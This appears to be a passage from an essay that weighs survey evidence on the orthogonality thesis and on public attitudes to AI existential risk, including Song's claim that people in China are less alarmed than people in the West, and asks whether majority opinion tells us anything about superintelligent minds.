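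The estimate is also out of date. In the PhilPapers surveys, support for internalism among comparable groups of philosophers fell from 35% in 2009 to 30% in 2020. Nobody answering in 2009 could have had the orthogonality thesis in mind, since Bostrom named it only in 2012. To find out what philosophers think of the thesis, someone would have to describe it to them and ask.

### Whether people in China are less alarmed

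In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song claims that there has been "much less panic in China than in the West" about existential risk from AI. Song attributes this to Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas, particularly that humans aren't the supreme beings in the universe and that change is normal. Daoist teaching already includes many immortals, so an AI could be just another kind of super-being.

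Song makes this claim sometimes about Chinese philosophers and sometimes about people in China generally, but gives no survey figures for either group. Checking the claim about people generally would require asking representative samples in several countries the same question. For example, YouGov's figure for Americans who worry that a technology will end the human race could be compared only with answers to the same question in China. Until someone makes that kind of comparison, Song's claim is best treated as an informed impression.

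Even if polls confirmed the difference, they wouldn't show that ancient philosophy caused it. People might be calmer because they have benefited from new technology, or because their newspapers carry less about extinction. Song also says that a human-centred outlook is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China, which makes it harder to attribute the public's calm to the opposite outlook.

People could be calmer about AI without expecting clever machines to be good. Song reports that many Chinese philosophers don't believe machines will become more intelligent than people. Someone can hold that view and still think a superintelligent machine would be terrible. Chinese philosophers also worry about the loss of human autonomy and the effect of care robots on family duties. A poll that asked only about extinction would miss these concerns.

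### Whether a majority's belief is evidence

Surveys can show what people assume about intelligence and goodness, but not whether they are right. A widely shared opinion is sometimes good evidence. If most sailors in a harbour expect a storm, a visitor should stay ashore, because the sailors have seen many similar skies and the weather that followed. Nobody has had that kind of practice with superintelligent machines. The people who rated OmegaAI were probably relying on what they know about other people, and metaethicists have never been able to check their theories against a mind much more capable than their own.
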